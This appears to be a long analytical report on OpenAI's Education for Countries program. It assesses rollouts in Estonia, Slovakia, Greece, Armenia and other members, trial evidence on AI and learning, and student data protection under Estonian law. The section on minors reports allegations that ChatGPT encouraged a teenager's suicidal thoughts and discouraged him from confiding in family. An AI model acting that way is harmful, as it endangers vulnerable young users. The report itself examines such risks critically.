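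Only the first tool, apparently Copilot, had reached teachers by 19 November. Some who had ordered it were still waiting, and the ministry told them to ask their school's IT administrator, Teraz.sk reported. Most school teachers therefore probably still lacked the ministry's ChatGPT licenses six months after Drucker announced them. The ministry had aimed to give every teacher in the country access to AI tools by the end of the year.

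The policy is firmer for students than for their teachers. AI is to become a compulsory part of lessons, first in academic secondary schools and later in the others. *Študentov čaká nová realita, AI bude povinnou súčasťou vyučovania* (Kohár, 2026) quotes a head teacher who warned that nobody knows how it will turn out. The warning was about the policy in general rather than OpenAI, but it is fair, because the research that the ministry has announced with OpenAI's support will look at university students in Bratislava and Košice and will reveal little about 15-year-olds.

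The ministry also works with Aricoma, a Czech IT services group. According to PyTorchKR, OpenAI's November report uses this as its example of a partnership that draws on local knowledge, and it advises governments to state the public purpose of such partnerships. A regional firm can help schools with technical problems in their own language, which would be hard for OpenAI to do from abroad. Because this brings in another company, the public should be able to see its fees and duties too.

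### Greece: results for start-ups, none for classrooms

Greece signed its memorandum on 5 September 2025, four months before the education program existed. According to OpenAI (2025), the agreement was for the Onassis Foundation, a Greek charitable foundation, to run a school pilot and for Endeavor Greece to run an accelerator for AI start-ups.

The pilot was to begin with teachers at upper secondary schools, chosen to include different regions and social backgrounds. This is a good design because a pilot made up of keen, well-equipped schools in Athens would reveal little about the rest of the country. The Onassis Foundation would bring the teachers on board and manage the pilot's daily work with local partners. OpenAI would help design the training and provide technical support.

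Supervision is the weaker part of Greece's pilot. The Onassis Foundation runs the project and also sits on the task force that oversees it, alongside the prime minister's office and the education ministry. The program was to expand after "successful outcomes", but the announcement did not define success, so Greece could expand it because teachers liked it, because they used it a lot or because students learned more.

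By July 2026 the pilot was under way in 20 schools, according to *Πρωτιά της Ελλάδας στην Ευρώπη για τη χρήση AI από νέους* (2026), an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis. It aimed to create a "digital Socrates" that would develop students' critical thinking, much like Estonia's questioning app. The article calls the schools *gymnasia*, which in Greece are lower secondary schools for students aged about 12 to 15, whereas the original plan was for upper secondary schools. This may be loose wording. If it isn't, the pilot has moved to younger children, who need closer supervision.

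The same article cites OpenAI's figure that 84% of young Greeks use AI, the highest share in Europe. A pilot in 20 schools can reach very few of them, so most Greek students' use of AI still depends on the tools they find themselves.

The only news about Greece in OpenAI's May update was that the accelerator had picked 21 start-ups from 240 applications. The start-ups receive OpenAI credits, advice from its engineers and a visit to its San Francisco headquarters. This may be good for the Greek economy, but it is an odd result to list for an education program. The update did not include the number of teachers trained, the level of use or any classroom results.

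### Italy, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United Arab Emirates

The other three of the first members are the hardest to assess. OpenAI wrote in May that they were "advancing this work" along with the others, but neither its launch announcement nor its May update gives the number of people with accounts in any of the three.

Italy's member is an association of universities, so progress there will probably depend on what each university decides to buy. The clearest Italian contribution so far is research from Bocconi University in Milan, which OpenAI's November report cites in its chapter on evaluation, according to PyTorchKR. One university's research doesn't show that Italian universities in general have adopted ChatGPT Edu.

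TechNewsTT's *Open AI announces education partnership with TT* covered the launch in Trinidad and Tobago in January, but mostly repeated OpenAI's own description of the program. The country has about as many people as Estonia, which is small enough for a national program to reach every secondary school fairly quickly. The United Arab Emirates has a much larger relationship with OpenAI through its data center in Abu Dhabi, but the data center isn't evidence that the country's students or teachers are using ChatGPT Edu.

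### Singapore: tools from several suppliers

Singapore joined in May 2026. OpenAI notes that the education ministry has been exploring AI tools "from different partners". The government is building its own tools with OpenAI's support and has not announced a number of ChatGPT accounts for schools.

The main example is language learning. Schools in Singapore teach mostly in English, and students also study a "mother tongue", usually Chinese, Malay or Tamil. Many need more speaking practice than a teacher with a full class can offer, and a chatbot can plausibly provide it. The goal is also narrow enough to test, because a school could compare students' speaking before and after using the tool, and with that of students who didn't use it.

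OpenAI also supports Codex hackathons for Singapore's teachers. It reports that about 43% of ChatGPT use by Singaporeans aged 18 to 24 relates to learning and education. OpenAI's Jayna Devani told Slovak journalists that the share across all ChatGPT conversations was 20%. The Singaporean figure shows demand among young adults, but "learning" can include having ChatGPT write an essay, and most people in that age group have already left school. OpenAI has given no results from Singapore's schools.

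### Armenia: accounts tied to a technology plan

Armenia's partners are OpenAI and the computing company Firebird. ARKA's *Firebird and OpenAI will provide 50,000 ChatGPT Edu subscriptions to Armenian students* (2026) reports that the education minister, Zhanna Andreasyan, said on 28 August that the tools would become available to schools and universities in September and that 50,000 subscriptions were planned. Students, teachers and researchers share this total, so it can cover only a fraction of the country's schools and universities, and some subscriptions may never be used.

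The accounts add to Armenia's existing school programs. Generation AI and STEP.ai teach students the basics of AI and how to use it safely, according to OpenAI's education newsletter. University faculty are also to receive training, and PAN.am reports that the authorities are giving school staff guidance on ChatGPT Edu.

Armenia has tied the program to its hopes for a technology industry more than any other member has. Firebird planned to launch a venture arm, Firebird Labs, in the third quarter of 2026. The venture arm aims to develop five companies a year in robotics, aerospace and life sciences, and selected participants in the wider project may be offered investment. This gives Firebird a business reason to help pay for talented young people to learn these tools. Those young people could benefit too, but a program with this purpose may look successful because of a few start-ups while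 most students gain very little. Access began only in September, so it is too early to judge either outcome.

Malta has not been named as a member of the program, but it appears in OpenAI's November report because its AIforAll scheme combines free access to AI with lessons in how to use it.

### Access, use and learning compared

In the table, "access" means licenses or tools that a member has offered or promised, and "activation" means accounts that people have opened. Kazakhstan's 44,000 active educators are listed under activation because they must have opened accounts, but one month of activity is too little to show regular use. A dash means there is no known figure for that stage.

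| Member | Access | Activation | Regular use | Self-reported benefit | Measured learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 19,674 students, 5,174 teachers | 63% of students, 75% of teachers | 29% and 41% in May 2026 | Teachers save 1.8 hours a week | Trial under way |
| Kazakhstan | 165,000 educators a year | At least 44,000 | – | 9 in 10 surveyed find it useful | – |
| Jordan | 1.6 million students, 90,000 teachers (planned) | About 266,000 students | – | – | Evaluation planned |
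| Slovakia | 20,000 in teacher training; about 80,000 school teachers offered four tools | – | – | University educators save about 5 hours a week | University study planned |
| Greece | Pilot in 20 schools | – | – | – | – |
| Singapore | Tools built by the government | – | – | – | – |
| Armenia | 50,000 subscriptions | – | – | – | – |
| Italy (CRUI), Trinidad and Tobago, United Arab Emirates | – | – | – | – | – |

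## Does giving students ChatGPT help them learn?

No member of Education for Countries has yet published measurements of student learning, so most of the evidence comes from trials elsewhere. Some trials measure how well students do a task with AI's help. Others measure how well students do once the AI is taken away, which is a better test of learning. AI can improve results on one of these measures and worsen them on the other.

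Suppose Mia and Leo can each solve 5 out of 10 equations. Mia practices with ChatGPT and gets 9 right on her homework, while Leo practices without it and gets 6. On a test without AI the following week, Mia solves 5 and Leo solves 7. Their teacher might think from the homework that ChatGPT helped Mia learn, but only Leo improved on the test.

Much the same happened in Türkiye, where Bastani and colleagues (2025) had about 1,000 high school students practice math in four 90-minute sessions. Students with a standard GPT-4 chatbot did better during the sessions, but on an exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had practiced on their own. The harm was smaller for another group, whose chatbot withheld answers and gave guidance supplied by teachers. Walker, Fesler and colleagues summarize this trial, and most of the others below, in a November 2026 review.

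### What Stanford's reviewers found

Researchers at Stanford University's SCALE Initiative published two reviews in 2026. Both rely on studies that can show whether a tool caused a change. Most of the studies are randomized controlled trials, which randomly assign people to groups so that the groups are alike on average at the start. The rest use groups that formed in some other way but seem similar enough to compare.

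The first review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, March 2026), searched more than 800 papers and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. Students did better at math practice, programming and writing while they had AI, but the effects were mixed when they worked without it. Tools that guided students through the reasoning looked more promising than general chatbots that just gave answers. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, came to a similar view in its 2026 *Digital Education Outlook*. It found that gains often disappear, and sometimes reverse, when students lose access to AI, according to *AI is in nearly every classroom*.

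By November the count had risen to 52 papers, 42 of them on tools for students. The new studies complicated the March findings in two ways. First, general chatbots can help people learn. In two trials with a total of 390 American undergraduates, students who used a chatbot to study unfamiliar technical subjects did better on later tests without AI than those who used other resources. In one of the trials, by Contractor and Reyes (2026), the gain was still there a week later. It lasted better among students who mainly asked for explanations than among those who mainly asked for essay drafts. However, the students chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for explanations may have been better students to begin with.

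Second, tools designed for teaching don't always work better than ordinary chatbots. Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American college students either the correct answer and an explanation at once, or encouragement and hints first. The students who got the answer at once scored higher on the final test. In a German trial with 241 students in grades 7 to 9, adding prompts about study strategies to a chatbot made no significant difference to what they learned.

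These results are directly relevant to Estonia's AI Leap app, which asks questions before it helps. Its designers had good reason to worry about a chatbot that does the homework, but delaying the answer doesn't by itself make a question useful. In the Turkish trial, teachers supplied guidance for the particular problems. An app that asks generic questions may only slow students down, which was the Estonian students' main complaint.

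The evidence still has large gaps. Most of the new studies took place at universities, and results from undergraduates may not apply to a 15-year-old who is still learning to write an argument. Many of the studies measured science or computing rather than reading or math. Most are preprints, and none shows that gains from AI last long term. *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026) describes a Harvard resource that draws on a much wider set of research and also finds that effects depend on the child's age and the skill.

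### How large are the effects?

Researchers often express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.25 standard deviations moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Walker and colleagues give these results for some of the larger trials:

| Students | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,423 in grades 7–8, Sierra Leone | Math lessons using Google's Gemini or ordinary lessons | Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations |
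| 770 in high school, Taiwan | The same AI tutor with exercises in an adaptive or a fixed order | Scores without AI rose by 0.15 standard deviations |
| 6,997 in grades 6–8, United States | Math practice with or without an AI tutor | No overall gain on a later test |
| 28,833 undergraduates, Türkiye | An online course with or without personal AI messages | Small gain at midterm, no significant gain in the final exam |

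The Sierra Leone result is the most encouraging for school systems, because it comes from ordinary classrooms over eight weeks. Teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning, a rival to ChatGPT's study mode, in half of their math lessons. But they also set the objectives, had students work in pairs and led class discussions, so the gain reflects the tool and the teaching together. Students who were already good at math gained more, which could widen the gap between them and weaker students. Google helped run the trial of its own product.

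The Taiwanese trial shows that the order of exercises matters. Both groups had an AI tutor, so it doesn't show whether having one is better than having none. In the American trial, the largest of the three in schools, the AI tutor slowed students down, so they completed fewer questions. When the platform required three correct answers in a row before a student could move on, the tutor improved results on one practiced item but not on the broader test.

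Volunteers in a trial may also use AI more carefully than students do at home. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) studied everyday behavior in 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an online math platform, from before and after ChatGPT came out. Problems written in words were easier to paste into a chatbot than problems based on graphs. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the word problems when unsupervised. On supervised questions, their odds of getting word problems right fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have got 70% right would get about 64% right.

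This comparison isn't randomized, so something else might have changed how students handled word problems. Still, it resembles the situation in member countries, where students have ordinary chatbots whatever their schools provide. Most of the trials used older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Newer models probably explain things better and make fewer mistakes, but they can also do more of the homework.

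### Does ChatGPT's study mode work?

OpenAI tested study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. According to OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), a control group studied with resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. Two other groups got slightly different versions of study mode, in sessions of about 40 minutes before each exam.

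In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group, enough to raise a score of 60 to 69. In neuroscience, their scores were slightly higher but not distinguishable from the control group's. OpenAI noted that technical problems had reduced some neuroscience students' study time. It compared everyone who was offered study mode, including students who barely used it, with everyone who wasn't. This intention-to-treat analysis suits a government's decision well because a ministry can offer a tool but can't make students use it.

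OpenAI concluded that AI that acts like a tutor can improve learning. The microeconomics result supports this, but the trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether study mode's questions and hints made the difference or whether any chatbot would have done as well. A comparison with ordinary ChatGPT would be more useful to schools, because their students can already use it.

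Kao and colleagues (2025) tested study mode on a younger group, 90 tenth-graders in Taiwan doing science inquiry activities. Students given study mode scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than those who got feedback from classmates or no extra help. Study mode did not significantly improve their ability to plan and monitor their own learning. A study of 90 students at one school is too small to settle the question.

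### One researcher, two results

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies with opposite results that Jing Liu of the University of Maryland released in October 2026. The first followed 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, who had access to Goblins, a math website. Teachers chose the problems, and an AI tutor helped through text, speech and drawings on a virtual whiteboard. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

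Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, equated this gain of 0.11 standard deviations to about three extra months of learning, but it would move an average student only from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The study also can't show that Goblins caused the gain, since students who practice more may be more motivated anyway. It shows more reliably that half of the students reached two problems a week, while many education products struggle to get more than about 5% of students to use them as intended. However, only 6% of students reached half an hour a week on Goblins, a more common standard for use.

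In the second study, Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 Maryland professors to add the university's own AI assistant to their classes. The other 15 taught the same courses without it. The assistant lowered students' engagement and grades. With only 30 professors, a few unusual classes could affect the average, but random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of cause than the Goblins study.

The two tools also differed in who controlled them. In Arizona, teachers chose which problems students worked on and could upload their own. This may have helped, but the studies don't test it. The university's approach is also worth copying, because its provost asked Liu to test the assistant before giving it to all 40,000 students, whereas Kazakhstan committed to its national rollout before testing.

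### What happens when teachers use it?

Member countries usually start with teachers, and there is fairly good evidence that AI helps with giving feedback. In two American university trials, teaching assistants who received AI drafts or suggestions gave students more feedback. In one of the trials, the students then produced better revisions but did not do significantly better on a later test.

In a trial with 259 science teachers in England, ChatGPT cut lesson planning time by 25 minutes a week, or 31%, without making the lessons worse. Estonian teachers reported saving 1.8 hours a week and Slovak lecturers reported saving five, but those figures cover all their work, not just planning.

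Using AI to save teachers time can harm their students. Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave some of 193 Turkish teachers a GPT-4o assistant for a semester and followed the 2,816 students of all 193. Students whose teachers had the assistant became less motivated and less confident, though nobody had told them their teachers were using AI. Average exam scores didn't change significantly, but they fell among students of weaker teachers. Teachers mostly used the assistant to produce classroom materials and accepted them with few changes. This may have caused the declines, but the trial doesn't prove it. If it did, ministries should put more effort into training teachers to judge and edit ChatGPT's output than into getting more of them to use it.

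### The Bocconi trial: better work, not measured learning

At Bocconi University, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues randomly assigned 1,053 first-year business and economics undergraduates to receive ChatGPT Edu with the GPT-4o model, training in causal reasoning, both, or neither. All the students worked on a real merchandising problem from a business, and experts judged their solutions.

ChatGPT raised the experts' ratings. The training didn't, but it made students' ideas more diverse and led them to explain why a solution should work. About half of ChatGPT's effect came from more coherent writing and a larger number of ideas. ChatGPT neither increased nor reduced the diversity of ideas, according to Renda in *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas*, an article from the university. At least on a short task, this is reassuring for people who fear that students with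 chatbots will all hand in the same answer.

OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) presents the two effects as complementary, which is fair. But students in the ChatGPT groups had access to ChatGPT while writing the answers that experts judged, so the trial measured performance with AI and can't show that they would solve the next problem better without it. The results may be as relevant to grading as to AI. If a chatbot can raise marks by making an answer more coherent, a teacher who grades only the answer will find it harder to tell who understands the business.

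Bocconi ran the trial with OpenAI's economic research team. The trial's public registration, *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making*, gives its dates as 29 to 31 October 2025 and lists eleven investigators, four of them from OpenAI. OpenAI says it supports research at Bocconi, but hasn't given the amount in its announcements. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient result. But this trial was not much of a test of OpenAI's willingness to publish bad news, because a supplier wouldn't mind the training's failure to raise ratings.

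### Why did students who use chatbots score lower in PISA?

In 2025, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, PISA, also asked students how they use chatbots. Those who used them for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science on average than those who didn't, according to PyTorchKR's summary of an article by Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation on PISA's original scale, where one standard deviation was 100 points.

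Hong (2026) reports in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* that students who used AI once or twice a week performed about as well as those who didn't use it. Frequent users scored lower, and El Mostrador's *Conclusiones PISA 2025* (2026) singles out daily use. Scores were also lower where chatbots wrote the work, unless lessons had taught students to check the output, according to Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026).

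None of this proves that chatbots lower scores, as Schleicher points out. Students who find science hard may turn to a chatbot more often because they need the help. Weak teaching or a lack of interest in school could also cause both heavy chatbot use and low scores. PISA tests different students in each round, so nobody can check whether the daily users were already behind before they had ChatGPT.

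Schleicher has sometimes gone further. In an interview, he said technology had weakened some of the more advanced learning processes (Himitian, 2026, *¿El uso de la IA explica los resultados de PISA?*). In the foreword to the PISA results, he also discusses the decline of deep reading, another possible reason for falling scores (Schleicher, 2026, *La IA no sustituye el pensamiento, lo pone a prueba*).

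OpenAI concluded from the debate that teachers become more important as AI becomes more capable. But Schleicher advised teachers and students to be careful with AI until there is more evidence that it consistently improves learning.

### What can the Estonian trial show?

The trial by the University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI should eventually provide the program's first real evidence on learning. It follows students aged 16 to 18 over several months. OpenAI has published a total of 20,000 students and AI Leap a total of more than 9,000. Both may be right. Close to 20,000 students were invited to use the AI Leap app, so OpenAI may be counting everyone who could take part and AI Leap only those who did.

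OpenAI calls the study a randomized controlled trial, but in its March announcement it did not explain what the researchers assign at random, which is the most important part of the design. It also gave no details of how students or their parents consent and no date for the results. OpenAI said only that it intended to publish more research over time.

The missing detail matters because almost all 10th and 11th graders already have access to the app, which leaves few similar students to compare them with. The researchers could instead compare different versions of the app, as OpenAI did with study mode, or encourage some randomly chosen students to use it more. Comparing versions would help AI Leap's developers find out which tutor works better, but it wouldn't show whether Estonian students learn more with the app than without it.

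Low use could also make the app's effect hard to detect. Only 29% of invited students used it in May. If it raised their scores by 10 points and did nothing for the rest, the average gain among everyone invited would be only 2.9 points, which a trial could easily miss. Comparing users with non-users wouldn't solve this, because students who choose an app that asks them questions are probably keener to learn already. And many students in any comparison group will be using ordinary chatbots, so the trial may compare one kind of AI with another.

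### How OpenAI measures learning

OpenAI created the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with Tartu and SCALE, and is using the Estonian trial to check whether it works. OpenAI has made it central to the whole program. The suite combines information on how the model behaves, how students respond and how their abilities change. OpenAI lists five parts, which might work like this for a student who is studying photosynthesis:

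1. Written instructions tell the model how to teach, for example by asking the student to explain the process first.
2. The student writes that plants get most of their mass from the soil, then corrects this after a hint. An automatic classifier marks the exchange as a "learning moment" in which the student fixed an error.
3. An automatic grader scores whether the student reached the goal and whether the model followed good teaching practice.
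4. Another grader compares the student's conversations over the following months, looking for signs of persistence or better planning.
5. The student takes standard tests of abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory in ChatGPT before, during and after the study.

Schools or governments can add exam scores, attendance records and classroom observations. OpenAI says it removes identifying details from all the data.

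The suite improves on a single exam in some ways. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) notes that it is designed to track persistence, motivation and creative problem-solving, all of which could decline while test scores rise. One good exam result won't reveal that a student gives up whenever ChatGPT isn't available. Following thousands of students for months could also help fill the biggest gap in the research, the lack of evidence on lasting effects.

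But conversations are an indirect measure of learning. The graders can see a student agree with a correct explanation, but not whether the student remembers it a month later. They also can't see work students do on paper, with a friend or in Gemini. One of OpenAI's measures, "productive engagement", includes how often students have useful interactions with the model. By that measure, a student who understood the topic after one question could look worse than one who needed ten. Exam scores and the standard tests are much better evidence, so a government should insist on seeing them separately from the graders' scores.

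### Can a supplier help to evaluate its own product?

OpenAI has good reasons to take part in this research. It holds the conversation data and can change the model to test a new teaching method, so outside researchers couldn't easily run such a study without the company. However, OpenAI also sells the product, helped choose the measures and delivers some of the tests through ChatGPT. It sensibly wants to use the results to improve its models, but a model tuned to score well with a particular grader will do so whether or not students learn more.

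SCALE has overlapping roles too. Its faculty director, Susanna Loeb, co-wrote both of the evidence reviews and is a partner in OpenAI's Estonian research. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, helps fund SCALE, and the November review includes trials of Google's products. There is little sign that these ties have made the reviews more favorable to AI. They report harm from GPT-4 in Türkiye, and the November review concludes that even AI built to support learning doesn't consistently improve it.

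A government could reduce the risk by having a university hold the data, choose the main outcome in advance and give at least one test outside ChatGPT. It would also help to follow OpenAI's own advice from November that suppliers shouldn't be able to veto an evaluation. In Estonia, Tartu and Stanford are well placed to work this way, but outsiders can't check that they do until they publish a full plan.

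### OpenAI's advice to governments in November 2026

In *Responsible AI in Education*, OpenAI set out five priorities for governments, which PyTorchKR lists with the main advice for each:

| Priority | Main advice |
|---|---|
| Set national goals for learning | State the educational question, who is responsible and what the evidence hasn't settled |
| Let educators lead | Put named people in charge and give teachers protected time and continuing training |
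| Choose partners who know local conditions | Define their public purpose and count the full cost |
| Protect human agency and teach AI literacy | Provide lessons in using AI along with access to it |
| Evaluate educational results | Use independent evaluations and keep signs of adoption separate from learning |

Most of this is sound, and OpenAI supports it with a survey by ThinkYoung, a think tank that studies young people. ThinkYoung surveyed 500 students aged 13 to 19 in each of ten European countries, including Estonia, Greece and Italy, between 14 April and 15 May 2026. 79% had used AI for homework or assignments, but only 47% had been shown how. OpenAI calls the difference a "guidance gap". If both figures refer to all students, between 32% and 53% had used AI for homework without anyone showing them how. EconoTimes' *OpenAI finds gap between students' AI use and school guidance* (2026)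 points out that OpenAI's post introducing the findings gave neither the dates nor the sample size.

A survey of American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's media use, had similar results. In it, 70% of high school students used AI for schoolwork, but only 27% of teens said a teacher had talked to them about using it safely. The surveys' questions differ too much to compare the two continents closely, but neither survey suggests that schools have kept up with students' use of AI.

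OpenAI's report left out the most useful figures from ThinkYoung's survey. Among students without guidance from a teacher, 36% had AI do their assignments, compared with 18% of those with guidance. Teachers who give guidance may also work in better schools or have more motivated students, so guidance may not account for the whole difference. Even so, teachers can explain when AI helps and when it gets in the way without their government buying licenses. The survey therefore supports OpenAI's case for training teachers more strongly than its case for supplying ChatGPT.

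The fifth priority matters most for judging the program. OpenAI acknowledges that activation, use and satisfaction aren't evidence of learning, so the user counts and favorable surveys it reported in May show only that people adopted the tools or liked them.

The same caution applies to bad reviews, including the low ratings Estonian students gave the AI Leap app. Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) had 344 English students aged 14 and 15 study two texts by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. The students preferred the chatbot and thought it helped them more, but those who used it without taking notes understood and remembered the least.

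## How are students and their data protected?

Protecting students who use ChatGPT at school involves three problems: what happens to the text they type, how the model responds to minors, and who is responsible if something goes wrong. A country can solve one without solving the others. For example, a good contract can keep conversations out of OpenAI's training data, but it won't stop a chatbot from giving bad advice to a 15-year-old in distress.

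### What happens to what students type?

This depends mostly on the kind of account.

| | Free personal account | ChatGPT Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI may train on conversations unless the user opts out | OpenAI doesn't train on conversations by default |
| Storage | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days | For a period the institution sets, then normally up to 30 days |
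| Access by the school | None | Administrators can get tools for exporting conversations |

In 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted. The order covered personal accounts but not ChatGPT Edu.

ChatGPT Edu protects students better from OpenAI, but it may let their school see more of what they write. A student who asks a chatbot about a pregnancy or a parent's drinking probably assumes that no teacher will read it. On a school account, whether a teacher can read it depends on the settings and national law.

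### Why Estonia had to change its law

AI Leap's student app opened months late because Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in teaching. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets a school use personal data for a task in the public interest if EU or national law sets out the purpose and the limits. Estonia's constitution also requires an act of parliament for any interference with privacy. The existing schools act listed the records that schools must keep, such as class registers, but did not cover a chatbot into which students can type anything. Estonia's data protection inspectorate pointed out the gap, according to the amendment's explanatory memorandum, Riigikogu's *Seletuskiri põhikooli- ja gümnaasiumiseaduse ning kutseõppeasutuse seaduse muutmise seadus* (2025).

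The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, closed the gap by adding a section to a bill on teachers' careers that it was already considering. It passed the bill on 17 December 2025. The section took effect on 8 January 2026, and students got the app later that month. The amended schools act, Riigikogu's *Põhikooli- ja gümnaasiumiseadus* (2010), now has these rules for AI applications in teaching:

- Schools may process students' basic details, what students enter for their coursework, and anything else they enter, including sensitive information.
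- Schools may keep the data for up to three months after a student leaves.
- Students must be able to delete whatever they entered for purposes other than coursework.
- School staff must not have access to that private material.
- If the app can't separate coursework from private material, students must be able to delete everything they typed, and staff must not have access to any of it.

The last rule covers most chatbots. Schoolwork itself can also be sensitive. The memorandum gives the example of a student who uses AI to analyze their own height and weight for a class assignment. The inspectorate at first opposed collecting such data but agreed to a version that allows it for teaching.

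On 23 September 2025, members of parliament discussed a drawback of keeping teachers out of students' conversations with the chatbot, according to committee minutes from the Riigikogu (2025). Margit Sutrop wanted the law to let AI support students' mental health as well as their studies, and pointed out that a teacher might sometimes need to see the data. Mirjam Reinthal, a lawyer at the education ministry, replied that the law was deliberately conservative and covered only teaching. The AI Leap app can direct a student in distress to support services, but if the student ignores the suggestion, the school may never find out. The rule still seems right for a chatbot, because students who expect teachers to read their conversations would probably take their worries to a personal account.

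Despite the time limit, a student who spends three years at an upper secondary school could leave with three years of conversations on file. The act also covers basic schools, where students may stay for nine years. The memorandum says each school is expected to set a shorter period if it doesn't need the data for that long. It also concludes that the overall effect on students' privacy is small, but that depends on schools setting these shorter periods.

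The act also does not cover vocational schools, which come under a separate law. AI Leap has since expanded to these schools, so they need their own legal basis.

### Training, research and profiling

Estonian schools may use the data only for teaching. The memorandum explains that this rules out training AI models on it, and that schools must ensure their supplier contracts respect the limit. The September 2026 guidance from the data protection inspectorate (Andmekaitse Inspektsioon), *Rakenduste kasutamine haridusasutuste töös*, is less strict. It makes schools responsible for preventing such use, but advises them to inform students if it is unavoidable. A school that relied on that advice could breach the limit parliament intended.

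The GDPR treats research as compatible with the original purpose of data collection, so researchers may study data that schools collected for teaching. The trial by the universities of Tartu and Stanford with OpenAI uses students' chat logs, according to Apolitical. Researchers may therefore analyze conversations even if there is a promise not to train models on them, and students should be told about both the promise and the research.

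Profiling means using someone's data to assess or predict things such as their performance, interests or behavior. An early draft of Estonia's law banned it, but officials dropped the ban because it would have prevented schools from offering personalized learning. Schools may now profile students as long as this doesn't have a significant negative effect on them. Sutrop worried that sorting students into groups could stigmatize them. The ministry answered that teachers may compare students for their own use but may not publish the comparison, which is only partly reassuring.

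### How should a chatbot treat a minor?

The best-known case against OpenAI involves Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about suicidal thoughts. He died in April 2025. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged those thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company had earlier acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Other families have sued since.

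OpenAI introduced several protections for young people over the following months:

- **Parental controls** (September 2025): A parent and a teenager link their accounts. The parent can then set quiet hours or switch off features such as voice and memory, and OpenAI may alert the parent if it detects signs of serious distress.
- **Age prediction** (January 2026): OpenAI estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the stated age, the age of the account and the times of day it is active. If the result is unclear, the user gets the teenage version.
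- **Age-appropriate behavior**: The teenage version limits content such as graphic violence, sexual role play and extreme dieting advice.

When it launched Education for Countries, OpenAI also promised AI literacy lessons for educators, made with Common Sense Media. In its January paper for Europe, OpenAI mentioned guidance from physicians and its Wellbeing Council, and a €500,000 grant program for local organizations that work on young people's safety and wellbeing. The program covers Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and its budget is less than a third of what Slovakia alone paid for a year of ChatGPT Edu.

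These measures were designed mainly for personal accounts. Age prediction adds little for schools, which already know their students' ages. Parental controls work only if a parent sets them up and the teenager keeps using the linked account. Personal accounts still matter a lot in member countries, because most students have them whatever their school provides. A ministry that relies on OpenAI's protections needs to know which also apply in its own version of ChatGPT.

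Independent tests have found risks for teenagers using ChatGPT. In the summer of 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental controls, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They judged 53% of 1,200 responses harmful. In November 2025, with the controls in place, Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory concluded that ChatGPT and three rival chatbots were still unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support, partly because the chatbots missed warning signs that built up over a long conversation.

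OpenAI has since replaced the models in both tests, and its newer ones may do better. Neither test covered ChatGPT Edu or the AI Leap app, which is supposed to recognize such signs. A published figure for how often the app recognizes them would be more useful to Estonian parents than the assurance that it can.

### Who is responsible when something goes wrong?

European data protection law distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, who handles it on the controller's behalf. When a school gives students AI accounts, the school is normally the controller and the supplier is the processor, but OpenAI is the controller when a student signs up for ChatGPT at home.

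In Estonia, the school uses the AI Leap foundation as its data processor, and the foundation in turn uses OpenAI. The school therefore carries the main legal responsibility for a service it neither built nor negotiated. Sutrop asked whether schools or lawmakers could see the foundation's contract with OpenAI. Kristel Niidas, an adviser at the justice ministry, replied that it wasn't public, because the foundation is a private legal entity. The state, however, pays for half the program. Schools' own contracts with the foundation must set the conditions for handling data, but parents can't check that OpenAI accepted the same conditions.

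Niidas also cautioned that a supplier can become a controller in addition to the school, depending on what its application does. The supplier would then be directly responsible for its own decisions about the data.

Andmekaitse Inspektsioon, Estonia's data protection inspectorate, says that before adopting an application, a school should find out where the supplier stores data, which subcontractors it uses and whether data leaves the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The school should also keep a list of its applications and name someone to assess new ones. It must carry out a risk assessment before using profiling, automatic grading or automatic recommendations. If there is a data breach, the supplier must tell the school without undue delay, and the school may then have to notify the inspectorate and the people affected.

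This is a long list for a small school with one part-time IT specialist. A national foundation can do much of the work once for all schools, which is probably the best argument for Estonia's arrangement, but each school remains legally responsible.

The EU AI Act adds duties that depend on what the AI does. A chatbot that explains photosynthesis faces fairly light rules. The strict "high-risk" rules cover systems that decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned or monitor exams for cheating.

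| Rules | Main duties of schools | Main duties of suppliers | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
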